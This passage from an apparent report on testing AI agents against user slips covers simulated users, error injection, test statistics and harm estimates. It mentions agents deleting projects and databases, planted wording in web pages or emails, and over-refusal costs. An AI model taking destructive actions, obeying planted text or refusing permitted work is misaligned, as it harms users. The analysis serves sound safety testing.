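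Developers can't choose which slips to test just by observing themselves. Liu, Xiao and colleagues studied chatbots built by teachers, comparing 900 conversations with the intended users to 741 with the teachers themselves. The typical conversation lasted 3.2 minutes for users and 1.3 minutes for teachers. Users came back after a break of more than half an hour in 12.4% of conversations, compared with 3.2% for teachers. A developer's quick trial will therefore tend to leave out interruptions, which are an ordinary cause of slips.

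### Generating errors by rule

A program can easily add errors to correct requests, as HIVE and MulTypo do with typing errors. The tester knows what the user meant and controls the error rate, but the rate may be unrealistic. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) instructs one simulated user to misspell roughly one word in five and never correct itself. That is about three times the rate for computer users and nearly twice the rate for phone users, by the rough conversion from the large typing studies.

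Where a rule puts the error also matters. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) imitates messages sent too early by cutting them off at random points. Most random cuts leave an obvious fragment, such as "Delete everything in the ba". But real users who press Enter too early tend to do so at the end of a phrase, which may often leave a complete, plausible instruction that is wrong, as in the earlier backup folder example.

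A more ambitious approach is to model how errors arise. *Simulating Errors in Touchscreen Typing* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes Typoist, a program that simulates the eyes, fingers and memory of someone typing a given phrase on a phone. The simulated typist may hit a neighbouring key, tap twice or forget a letter. The typist sometimes looks up to proofread, and may notice and fix an error or miss it. With different settings, the program reproduced the main features of errors recorded from groups such as older people and people with Parkinson's disease.

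Typoist includes proofreading, so its output contains the errors that remain after correction, which are the ones an AI system receives. Testers could also use it to find slips that HIVE and MulTypo exclude, such as typing 500 for 50, which results from the same double tap as typing "papper" for "paper". But it starts from a phrase the typist is copying, so it can't produce a forgotten attachment or a wrong recipient.

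### How closely simulated users resemble people

Unlike a list of altered prompts, a simulated user can answer an agent's questions and react to its work. But language models playing users are unusually easy to work with. In the Oxford medical trial, simulated patients did far better than real ones, and later comparisons mostly point the same way.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulators bring the same 165 airline and shopping problems to the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. People wrote short messages in 29% of their turns, while the simulator based on GPT-4o did so in 1%. Simulators also tended to supply order numbers and other details at the start, so the agent seldom had to handle missing information.

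*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared seven simulators with a thousand real conversations on 16 subjects, using a grammar checker to find errors. Real users had an error rate of 9.17, while five simulators had lower rates, between 1.98 and 6.52, and two had slightly higher ones, 9.91 and 10.77. The common view that simulated users write too correctly is therefore true of most simulators but not all.

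A simulator can also have a realistic average error rate but still make unrealistic errors. The simulator with a rate of 9.91 was GPT-5.2 playing "a human user". When the researchers gave GPT-5.2 a more detailed character, its average fell to 6.52, further from the human figure, but the distribution of its errors across conversations became more human. A grammar checker can't detect a wrong date that is spelt correctly, so neither figure shows whether the simulators produce plausible wrong inputs as often as people do.

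Studies disagree on whether simulated users cause fewer failures than real ones. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with a simulator. They attributed 62.2% of the failures with people to the user alone, compared with 40.0% of those with the simulator. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) reports the reverse, with people responsible for 21% of failures and the simulators it compared responsible for 35% or more. The two studies used different simulators and different versions of the benchmark, and they may have distinguished user errors from agent errors differently. In both, the user's share of failures differs between people and simulators, so a tester can't use simulated conversations to estimate how often real users are at fault.

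Results also depend on which model plays the user and which people it simulates. Seshadri and colleagues found that switching simulators changed an agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points. Simulated success rates differed from real ones by an average of 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A slip profile based on simulators could therefore be least accurate for people the agent already serves worse.

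Asking a simulator to behave more realistically does not reliably make it more like a person. When Zhou and colleagues gave one simulator instructions based on their findings, some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. They recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to check that the conclusions hold.

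### Simulators that copy human error

Benchmark designers usually want the simulated user to be accurate. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), for example, cites the fact that only 4 of 312 simulated replies were wrong as a sign of reliability. Testing slips instead requires a simulated user that makes mistakes the way people do, and several recent projects have come closer to providing one.

*UserSWE* (2026) gives some of its simulated programmers a plausible but wrong idea of what causes a fault, and takes the frequency of each type of user from real sessions. These wrong ideas are mistakes rather than slips, but the same method would work for a slip profile.

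Leong and colleagues tested whether simulators with an artificially limited memory forget as people do. They played short passages about invented things, such as a fruit called the mirelon, to 201 people, and gave transcripts to 27 models. People answered 46.7% of the questions exactly right. Some simulators matched this score, and also how much people gained from repetition and lost from a second, similar passage. A simulator that dropped facts at random did as well on these measures as any other, but no simulator matched people on which questions were hard.

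Most of the models failed by leaving out true statements, while people also accepted false ones that sounded right, and did so more often after hearing about something similar. This difference matters for testing slips because a forgetful simulator will leave out the dose of a medicine, while a real person will sometimes confuse it with the dose of another medicine and confidently state the wrong one, which is much harder for an assistant to catch.

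Testers can also start from recordings of real sessions. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) take a recorded session between a programmer and a coding agent and work out what the programmer wanted and why they objected to the agent's work. They then build a simulator of the programmer that can react when a new agent does something different. Its replies scored 53.2 out of 100 for similarity to the programmer's real ones, the highest of the simulators they tested but still far from an exact match.

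Like logs, this method misses slips that the user never noticed. Kim and colleagues infer the user's aims from what the user wrote and the results they accepted. If a programmer named the wrong file and never noticed, that file becomes part of the simulated programmer's goal, and an agent that questioned it would appear to be wasting the user's time.

Simulators make unplanned errors too, which can distort a measurement. In *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026), one simulator completed 62.8% of its tasks correctly when the assistant reported only success or failure, and 92.8% when the assistant repeated what it had just tried. With the terse assistant, the simulator lost track and gave up on a taxi booking after trying three of the five car models. A tester who didn't read the conversation might blame the assistant for the failed booking.

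It therefore seems safer to add slips from outside the simulator. The tester gives the simulated user a clear intention and lets it write its message, then a separate program changes the message before the agent receives it. The simulated user isn't shown the change, so it responds as if it had asked for the right thing and can object only if the agent's reply reveals the change. It will probably read that reply more carefully than most people would, so the tester still needs data on how often people overlook a wrong name in a confirmation.

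### What an automated search can show

When a search such as AutoElicit succeeds, it proves a failure exists and gives the developer something to fix, but it doesn't show how often the failure occurs. Zhao compares finding failures and measuring their frequency to driving lessons and a driving test. An instructor makes the learner repeat the hardest manoeuvres, while an examiner asks for something closer to an ordinary journey, so the lessons would be a poor basis for estimating the driver's accident rate.

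A developer can still use logs to estimate how often a slip found by search occurs. AutoElicit's request to clean up "untracked files" led an agent to delete a whole project. The developer could count how often users write that phrase, check a sample to see what they meant, and add the case to the profile with its real share. If almost nobody writes it, the case remains useful as a regression test, which checks that an old fault has not returned, but it adds almost nothing to the overall rate.

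### Reweighting a lopsided test set

Testers often have good reason to include more of a rare slip than users produce. If plausible wrong inputs are 2% of real slips, a test set of 1,000 that follows the profile contains only 20 of them. Suppose the tester instead makes them half of the set, and the system fails on 10% of them and on 0.5% of all other slips. The raw failure rate is:

0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 0.5% = 5.25%

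This figure describes the test set. To describe users, the tester replaces the shares in the test set with the real ones:

0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 0.5% = 0.69%

The raw figure is more than seven times too high. It would have been too low if the tester had included too few plausible wrong inputs. These inputs contribute 0.20 of the 0.69 points in the reweighted sum, so they make up 2% of the slips but cause 29% of the failures.

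Including more tests of a rare slip improves some estimates but worsens others. The table compares ways of dividing 1,000 tests, using the same failure rates. A standard error is the typical size of the error due to chance.

| Plausible wrong inputs in the test set | Standard error of their failure rate | Standard error of the overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (same share as in real use) | 6.7 points | 0.26 points |
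| 80 | 3.4 points | 0.24 points |
| 500 (half the set) | 1.3 points | 0.31 points |

The even split gives by far the best estimate for plausible wrong inputs but a slightly worse one for slips overall, because it leaves fewer tests for the other 98% of slips. The overall estimate is best when the number of tests for each kind of slip is proportional to its share of all slips × √(*f* × (1 − *f*)), where *f* is its failure rate. Here that means testing about 80 plausible wrong inputs. A tester doesn't know *f* in advance, so they need to run a small pilot test to make a first guess.

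The reweighted failure rate is reliable only if the shares are accurate. If the 2% came from a log in which users notice visible errors five times as often as less visible ones, the true share would be about 9%, and the overall failure rate would be 1.4%, twice the first estimate. More tests of the system would not reveal that the share was wrong. A tester who is unsure of a share should report the overall failure rate for both a low and a high estimate of that share.

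Reweighting also requires the tester to know how likely each case was to be chosen. It works for 500 cases drawn at random from a defined class, but not for the output of a search, because a phrase that a program reached after ten rewrites has no known chance of selection.

### What a test without failures shows

Suppose a system handles 3,000 test slips without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)^3000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.001. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 1 in 1,000, since a system with a higher rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of runs of 3,000 slips. The rule of thumb that the bound is 3/*n* after *n* slips without a failure comes from the same calculation, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

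The bound applies to the overall mix of slips in the test. If 2% of the 3,000 cases are plausible wrong inputs, such as a wrong dose, the test includes only 60 of them, and the bound for them is 3/60, or 5%. A system that mishandles one in 25 of these inputs would still have about a 9% chance of passing all 60.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. Test sets often contain many versions of a few situations. Suppose the 3,000 cases are 100 situations with 30 wordings each. If the system always handles all the wordings of a situation in the same way, the tester has really run 100 tests, and the bound is 3%. In between, statisticians use an approximate effective number of tests:

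*n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

Here *m* is the number of versions of each situation and *r* is the correlation between their results. With 30 versions and a correlation of only 0.1, the 3,000 tests give as much information as about 770 independent ones, and the bound rises to about 4 in 1,000. When nothing has failed, the tester can't estimate the correlation from the results, and has to estimate it from an earlier version of the system or assume a cautious value.

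An automatic judge adds a further error. If it misses a fifth of real failures, the bound on the failure rate has to rise by a quarter, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 800. Slip tests often don't need a model as judge, because the tester has recorded what the user intended and a program can check the result, for example by confirming that the right folder still exists.

A developer can also start from the required bound and calculate how many tests to run. In Zhao's example, a customer-support assistant should be accepted only if the 95% upper bound on serious failures is below 2.5% per billing dispute. If there are no failures, 119 independent conversations are enough. If one fails, the developer needs about 190 in total. The developer should plan for this before starting, because stopping as soon as the results look good makes the bound too optimistic. A new model, system prompt or group of users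 can invalidate the old result, and the developer then has to test again.

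## Weighing slip failures against other risks

A failure rate gives a lost draft and a lost database the same weight. To decide which failures to prevent first, a developer also has to know how much harm each one does and how often users have the chance to cause it. For one kind of slip over a fixed period, such as a month:

expected harm = opportunities × slip probability × conditional failure rate × chance that recovery fails × severity

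The opportunities for a slip are the occasions on which a user could make it. For example, the opportunities to name the wrong database are the requests that name a database, which may be a small share of all requests. As before, the slip probability describes users and the conditional failure rate describes the system. Recovery fails when nobody notices the damage and undoes it in time. Severity is the size of the lasting harm, measured in money, hours of lost work or any other unit that lets a developer compare harms.

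Developers should estimate the chance that recovery fails only from cases where a slip got past the system, as with the approval rate in the earlier database example. An approval prompt can count towards either the failure rate or recovery, but counting it in both makes the system look safer than it is.

Severity depends on the situation as well as the slip. Under the international standard IEC 62366-1, *Medical devices Part 1 Application of usability engineering to medical devices* (2015), an error in using a device has no severity of its own. In the standard's example, misreading 140 as 141 on a blood-glucose meter might cause no problem, while misreading it as 240 would lead to harm. A tester who groups all wrong numbers together will therefore average harmless cases with dangerous ones.

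Reversibility affects two of the terms. A good backup lowers the chance that recovery fails, but even a successful recovery has a cost. Grigorev got the DataTalks.Club database back, after a day without it and with a permanently higher support bill. To include such costs, a developer can replace the last two terms of the formula with:

(chance that recovery fails × permanent harm) + (chance that it succeeds × temporary harm)

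If restoring a database works 99% of the time, and the permanent harm is 10,000 and the temporary harm is 50, the expected harm is (0.01 × 10,000) + (0.99 × 50) = 100 + 49.5 = 149.5. Temporary harm makes up about a third of that total.

Developers have begun to measure how many of agents' actions are reversible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. Claude judged that only 0.8% were irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that takes 100 actions per task would take nearly one irreversible action per task on average. Claude also saw each action in isolation, so it usually couldn't tell whether a file being deleted had a backup.

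The same study scored each action's risk from 1 (no consequences if something goes wrong) to 10 (possible substantial harm). These scores are useful for sorting actions, but they can't serve as the severity term, because the worst action would then count as only ten times as bad as the mildest.

### Three rules for setting priorities

A developer can rank slips by expected harm, using the whole formula. A severity-first rule ranks them by how much harm they could do and largely ignores how often they happen. A worst-case rule compares protections instead. For each protection, the developer calculates the expected harm that would remain at every slip probability the evidence allows, then picks the protection whose highest expected harm is lowest. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) recommends a rule of this kind for cases where nobody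 can settle on a single probability.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that users have equally many opportunities to make two slips and can't recover from either.

| Slip | Slip probability | Conditional failure rate | Severity | Expected harm per opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message to the wrong recipient | 0.001 | 0.3 | 10 | 0.003 |
| Deletion of the wrong database | 0.00001 | 0.2 | 10,000 | 0.02 |

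The deletion ranks first by severity and also by expected harm, even though users make that slip a hundred times less often than the message slip. But if the probability of the deletion slip is really 0.000001, its expected harm falls to 0.002 and the message ranks first by that measure. Estimates from human reliability analysis (HRA) are often wrong by a factor of ten, so the ranking by expected harm is uncertain.

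The tester can still calculate where the order of the two risks changes. Their expected harms are equal when the probability of naming the wrong database is 1.5 in a million, so the tester only has to decide whether the true probability is above or below that. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that it is below would take about 2 million requests with no such slip. The same calculation works for the severities, which are also judgements. With the original slip probabilities, the deletion ranks first as long as losing the database is more than 150 times as bad as misdirecting a message.

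If the developer can eliminate only one of the two failures, wrongly choosing one may also do much less harm than wrongly choosing the other.

| True probability of naming the wrong database | Harm left after fixing messages | Harm left after fixing deletions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| 10 in a million | 0.02 | 0.003 |
| 100 in a million | 0.2 | 0.003 |

The worst-case rule favours fixing deletions, because that choice is slightly worse if the slip is very rare and far better otherwise. The rule still favours it if the figure for messages could also be ten times too low, since fixing deletions would then leave at most 0.03.

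Brown and Cox add that information has no value if it can't change a decision. A developer who would fix deletions first at any plausible slip rate doesn't need to measure the rate before starting. The same is true of a developer who has the resources to fix both problems, or who has a single protection that works for both.

### Why medical regulators put severity first

Medical device makers have had to choose among these rules for years. IEC 62366-1 requires a manufacturer to list the foreseeable ways that using the device could lead to harm. The manufacturer then tests the finished device on all of them, or on a subset chosen by the severity of the potential harm. Probability is left out because, according to IEC, "no validated techniques are known to exist" for predicting how likely a person is to make an error when using a device. The standard's guidance allows manufacturers to include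 probability in the ranking only where data justify it, such as data from earlier versions of the same device.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a similar view in *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), which describes the probability of use errors as "very difficult to determine" and adds that many errors are discovered only when people try the device in a simulation. It therefore tells manufacturers to look for critical tasks, which could cause serious harm if a user did them wrongly or not at all. According to Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026), a revision in August 2026 updated the definitions but left these core expectations unchanged.

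The form that the FDA now recommends for this analysis reflects the same distrust. *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (Fiala and Maiorana, 2026) presents a table with columns for the task, the possible error, the hazardous situation, the harm, its severity, whether the task is critical, the protection, and how the manufacturer tested that protection, but none for probability. Past experience still matters when a manufacturer decides whether to send the FDA new test results. In one example, an infusion pump that replaces its old controls with a touchscreen needs a new study with users, partly because such devices have a history of errors. A simple single-use blood lancet doesn't need one, although some of its tasks are critical.

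Nuclear regulators rely far more on probabilities. NRC staff use probabilistic risk assessment when they review proposed changes to a plant's licence. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2022) describes a method designed to supply the human error estimates for these assessments. In March 2026 the NRC published Part 53, a licensing rule for advanced reactors. Mondaq's legal analysis *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings* describes risk assessment as central to the new rule but largely complementary under the older ones.

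The difference probably comes from what each regulator has to decide, since the tests of HRA showed that nuclear engineers aren't better at prediction. A nuclear regulator wants to know how likely a whole plant is to suffer damage to the reactor core, and can only get that figure by adding up many small probabilities. A device regulator can ask the manufacturer to redesign a confusing button whether people press it wrongly once in a hundred times or once in ten thousand.

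AI agents don't fit either model neatly. An infusion pump has a limited set of functions, but an agent that can run any command could do serious harm during almost any task, so a severity-first rule may mark nearly everything as critical. On the other hand, a company with millions of users can collect the kind of data that IEC asks for. A developer could reasonably start with the most severe slips and add probabilities as the logs grow. Until then, the developer can sort slips into broad bands, each covering probabilities ten times higher than the last. *Risk-based evaluation of machine learning-based classification methods used for medical devices* notes that the medical risk management standard accepts graded levels like these because exact numbers are often impossible to get.

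AI developers could also score near misses by how likely they were to end in harm, as the NRC has done for nuclear plants. In a study of events in which human performance had contributed to risk, the NRC calculated each event's conditional core damage probability, the chance that such an event would go on to damage the core. If a user cancels a wrong deletion at the final prompt, and experiments suggest that four in five users would have approved it, the near miss would count as 0.8 of a wrong deletion.

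### Why attacks need a separate calculation

Replacing the slip probability in the same formula with the probability of an attack is not a sound way to choose which tests to fund. Brown and Cox explain that an attacker can find out what the defender has protected and choose something else. If a defender ranks five possible attacks by likelihood and guards against the top two, an attacker who knows the ranking may pick the third. Acting on the estimate has then made it wrong, because the attacks the defender considered most likely never happen.

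Keeping the ranking secret doesn't solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In Brown and Cox's example, an attacker chooses between plan A, which has a 30% chance of working, and plan B, which has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, which cuts the deaths from that plan to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts the deaths from either to 200,000. Plan B looks like the attacker's obvious choice, so an ordinary risk assessment recommends protecting heavily against plan B.

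But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether plan B will work. The attacker uses it in the 60% of cases where it will and switches to plan A in the rest. The expected number of lives saved is then:

- defending only against B: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000
- defending against both: 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

Splitting the defence is better, even though the defender's original estimates of success were correct.

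Slips don't shift toward an agent's remaining weaknesses. Users who mistype folder names won't start mistyping dates because an agent has become better at catching wrong folders. Protection can still affect slip rates, as when people grow careless because the undo button has always worked, but careless users aren't searching for a slip that the developer forgot to test.

Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, used a simple linear model to find the best way to divide a limited budget among sites threatened by chance or by an adversary. The defender should concentrate the money on the sites where it reduces harm the most if the threat is chance, and spread it to protect the most vulnerable sites if the threat is an adversary. Both approaches differ from the common practice of giving each site a share in proportion to its risk.

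A developer should therefore list slips and attacks separately when deciding what to test. It should spend its money for slips wherever that removes the most expected harm, even if some rare slips remain untested. Its money for attacks should go to whichever weakness is currently easiest to exploit, since attackers will move there as others are fixed.

No formula can determine how much effort to put into each list, because the probability of an attack depends partly on how the developer divides that effort. A developer can still try several divisions under different assumptions about attackers and avoid any division that does very badly under at least one assumption. Tight permissions and tested backups should probably come before either list, because they limit the damage from both slips and attacks.

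### What protection costs

A protection is worth having only if it prevents more harm than it causes. Suppose one unit of severity in the earlier example is an hour of work. Wrong deletions then waste an average of 0.02 hours, or 72 seconds, per opportunity. A preview that caught half of them would save an average of 36 seconds per opportunity. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the best preview took about 17 seconds longer to judge than a short description, so showing it before every deletion would be worthwhile.

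Showing the same preview before every message would take 17 seconds and save about 5. If the slip were ten times rarer, the preview would save less than 4 seconds per deletion, so it would not be worth showing before deletions either. An agent that showed it for only one deletion in twenty, when something looked odd, would add less than a second per deletion on average. That would be worthwhile even for the rarer slip if the agent still caught half of the wrong deletions, but catching that many would be difficult when the wrong input looks plausible.

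Every needless prompt also makes users less likely to read the next one, an effect that is harder to measure and that these sums leave out. In Anthropic's study of agents, 13% of the stops that Claude Code initiated were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, and 11% were to get approval. Anthropic warns that some of Claude Code's questions may be unnecessary. A developer could estimate how many by counting those whose answers did not change what the agent did next.

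Refusals can burden users even more than questions do. If the slip probability is 0.00001, an agent that refused every deletion would turn away about 100,000 correct requests for each slip it stopped. Many of those users would presumably then do the deletion by hand, and they can slip there too.

Delay can do harm directly. In IEC's example, slow operation of a defibrillator, a device that restarts a heart with an electric shock, lowers the patient's chance of survival. An assistant has a similar fault if it asks four careful questions before telling someone with a sudden, terrible headache to call an ambulance. The standard's order of preference avoids some of this delay by putting designs that are safe in themselves first, then barriers and active alerts, with written warnings as the last resort. An undo function fits near the top of that order because it takes no time from people who don't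 need it.

### Who slips more often

Some users make more slips than others. The FDA asks device makers to consider traits such as dexterity, eyesight, memory, literacy and language skills, all of which could affect how someone uses an AI system. A person with a tremor may press a key twice and type 500 instead of 50. Someone writing in a second language may misspell more words and find it harder to spot a wrong detail in a confirmation.

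Second-language writers also make errors that are not slips, such as misunderstanding an English word. A German speaker who asks an agent to "eventually delete the old files" may mean "possibly", which is the meaning of the German word *eventuell*. The agent still receives a plausible wrong input, as it could after a slip.

There seem to be no published slip rates for AI users by disability or first language. Arithmetic shows how easily an average could hide a difference. Suppose 95% of users make a certain slip once in 1,000 opportunities and the other 5% make it ten times as often. The average is:

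0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.00145

This average is close to the majority's rate and about a seventh of the minority's, although the minority makes a third of all the slips. If a redesign halved the majority's slips and left the minority's unchanged, the average would fall by a third and the redesign would look like a success.

The other terms in the formula can widen the gap. If the same 5% are also half as likely to notice a slip in time, or if the system handles their misspellings worse, their expected harm rises further. Gourabathina and colleagues found that typing errors made models' medical advice less stable, so people who type with difficulty may get less reliable advice even when they recover from every slip they notice.

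Protections can also be unfair. Typing a database's name before deleting it takes most people a few seconds, but it may take much longer for someone who controls a computer with a single switch, and it gives them another chance to slip. A developer should therefore measure the burden of a protection separately for the groups who will find it hardest to use.

Device makers already have to do something like this. The FDA expects them to run their final tests with representative users from each distinct user population. IEC also advises testers to note when a participant hesitates or struggles but finishes the task correctly, since the same feature may cause another user to make an error. Such signs may be rare in a small study. *Usability vulnerabilities of elderly adults in at-home COVID-19 self-test kits*, a study of 303 participants, reported one close call and three difficulties, and left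 them out of the analysis because there were so few. An AI company could look for the same signs across millions of sessions, such as a user rewriting a request several times before sending it.

### What a safety report could publish

System cards already report some conditional failure rates, such as how often an agent takes a destructive action in a test. They could also include a table based on the FDA's, with a row for each serious slip and columns for the probabilities that the FDA leaves out. The next table shows one such row, laid out vertically, with invented entries.

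| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Slip | The user names the live database instead of the test one |
| Harm and severity | Permanent loss of customer records; 10,000 hours of work |
| Opportunities | 200,000 deletion requests a month |
| Slip probability | 10 in a million (plausible range 1 to 100); from HRA, not yet checked against logs |
| Conditional failure rate | 20% (100 of 500 independent tests) |
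| Chance that recovery fails | 6% (3 of 50 attempts to restore a backup) |
| Expected harm | 240 hours a month (range 24 to 2,400) |
| Protection and its cost | A preview before one deletion in twenty; about 17 seconds each |
| Groups tested separately | Screen-reader users; people writing in a second language |

The range for expected harm covers only the uncertainty in the slip probability, which is by far the largest source of uncertainty here. A reader who disagrees with an entry can change it and recalculate. The source of each number matters as much as its value, because an estimate from HRA and a count from a million requests deserve very different levels of trust. A company that considers its traffic figures confidential can give the expected harm per million opportunities.

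Publishing this table will not change how people slip, whereas a detailed list of successful attacks could help the next attacker. But if a user's slip makes an agent delete too much, an attacker could plant the same wording in a web page or an email. In such cases, a company could publish the failure rate straight away and withhold the exact wording until it has fixed the fault.
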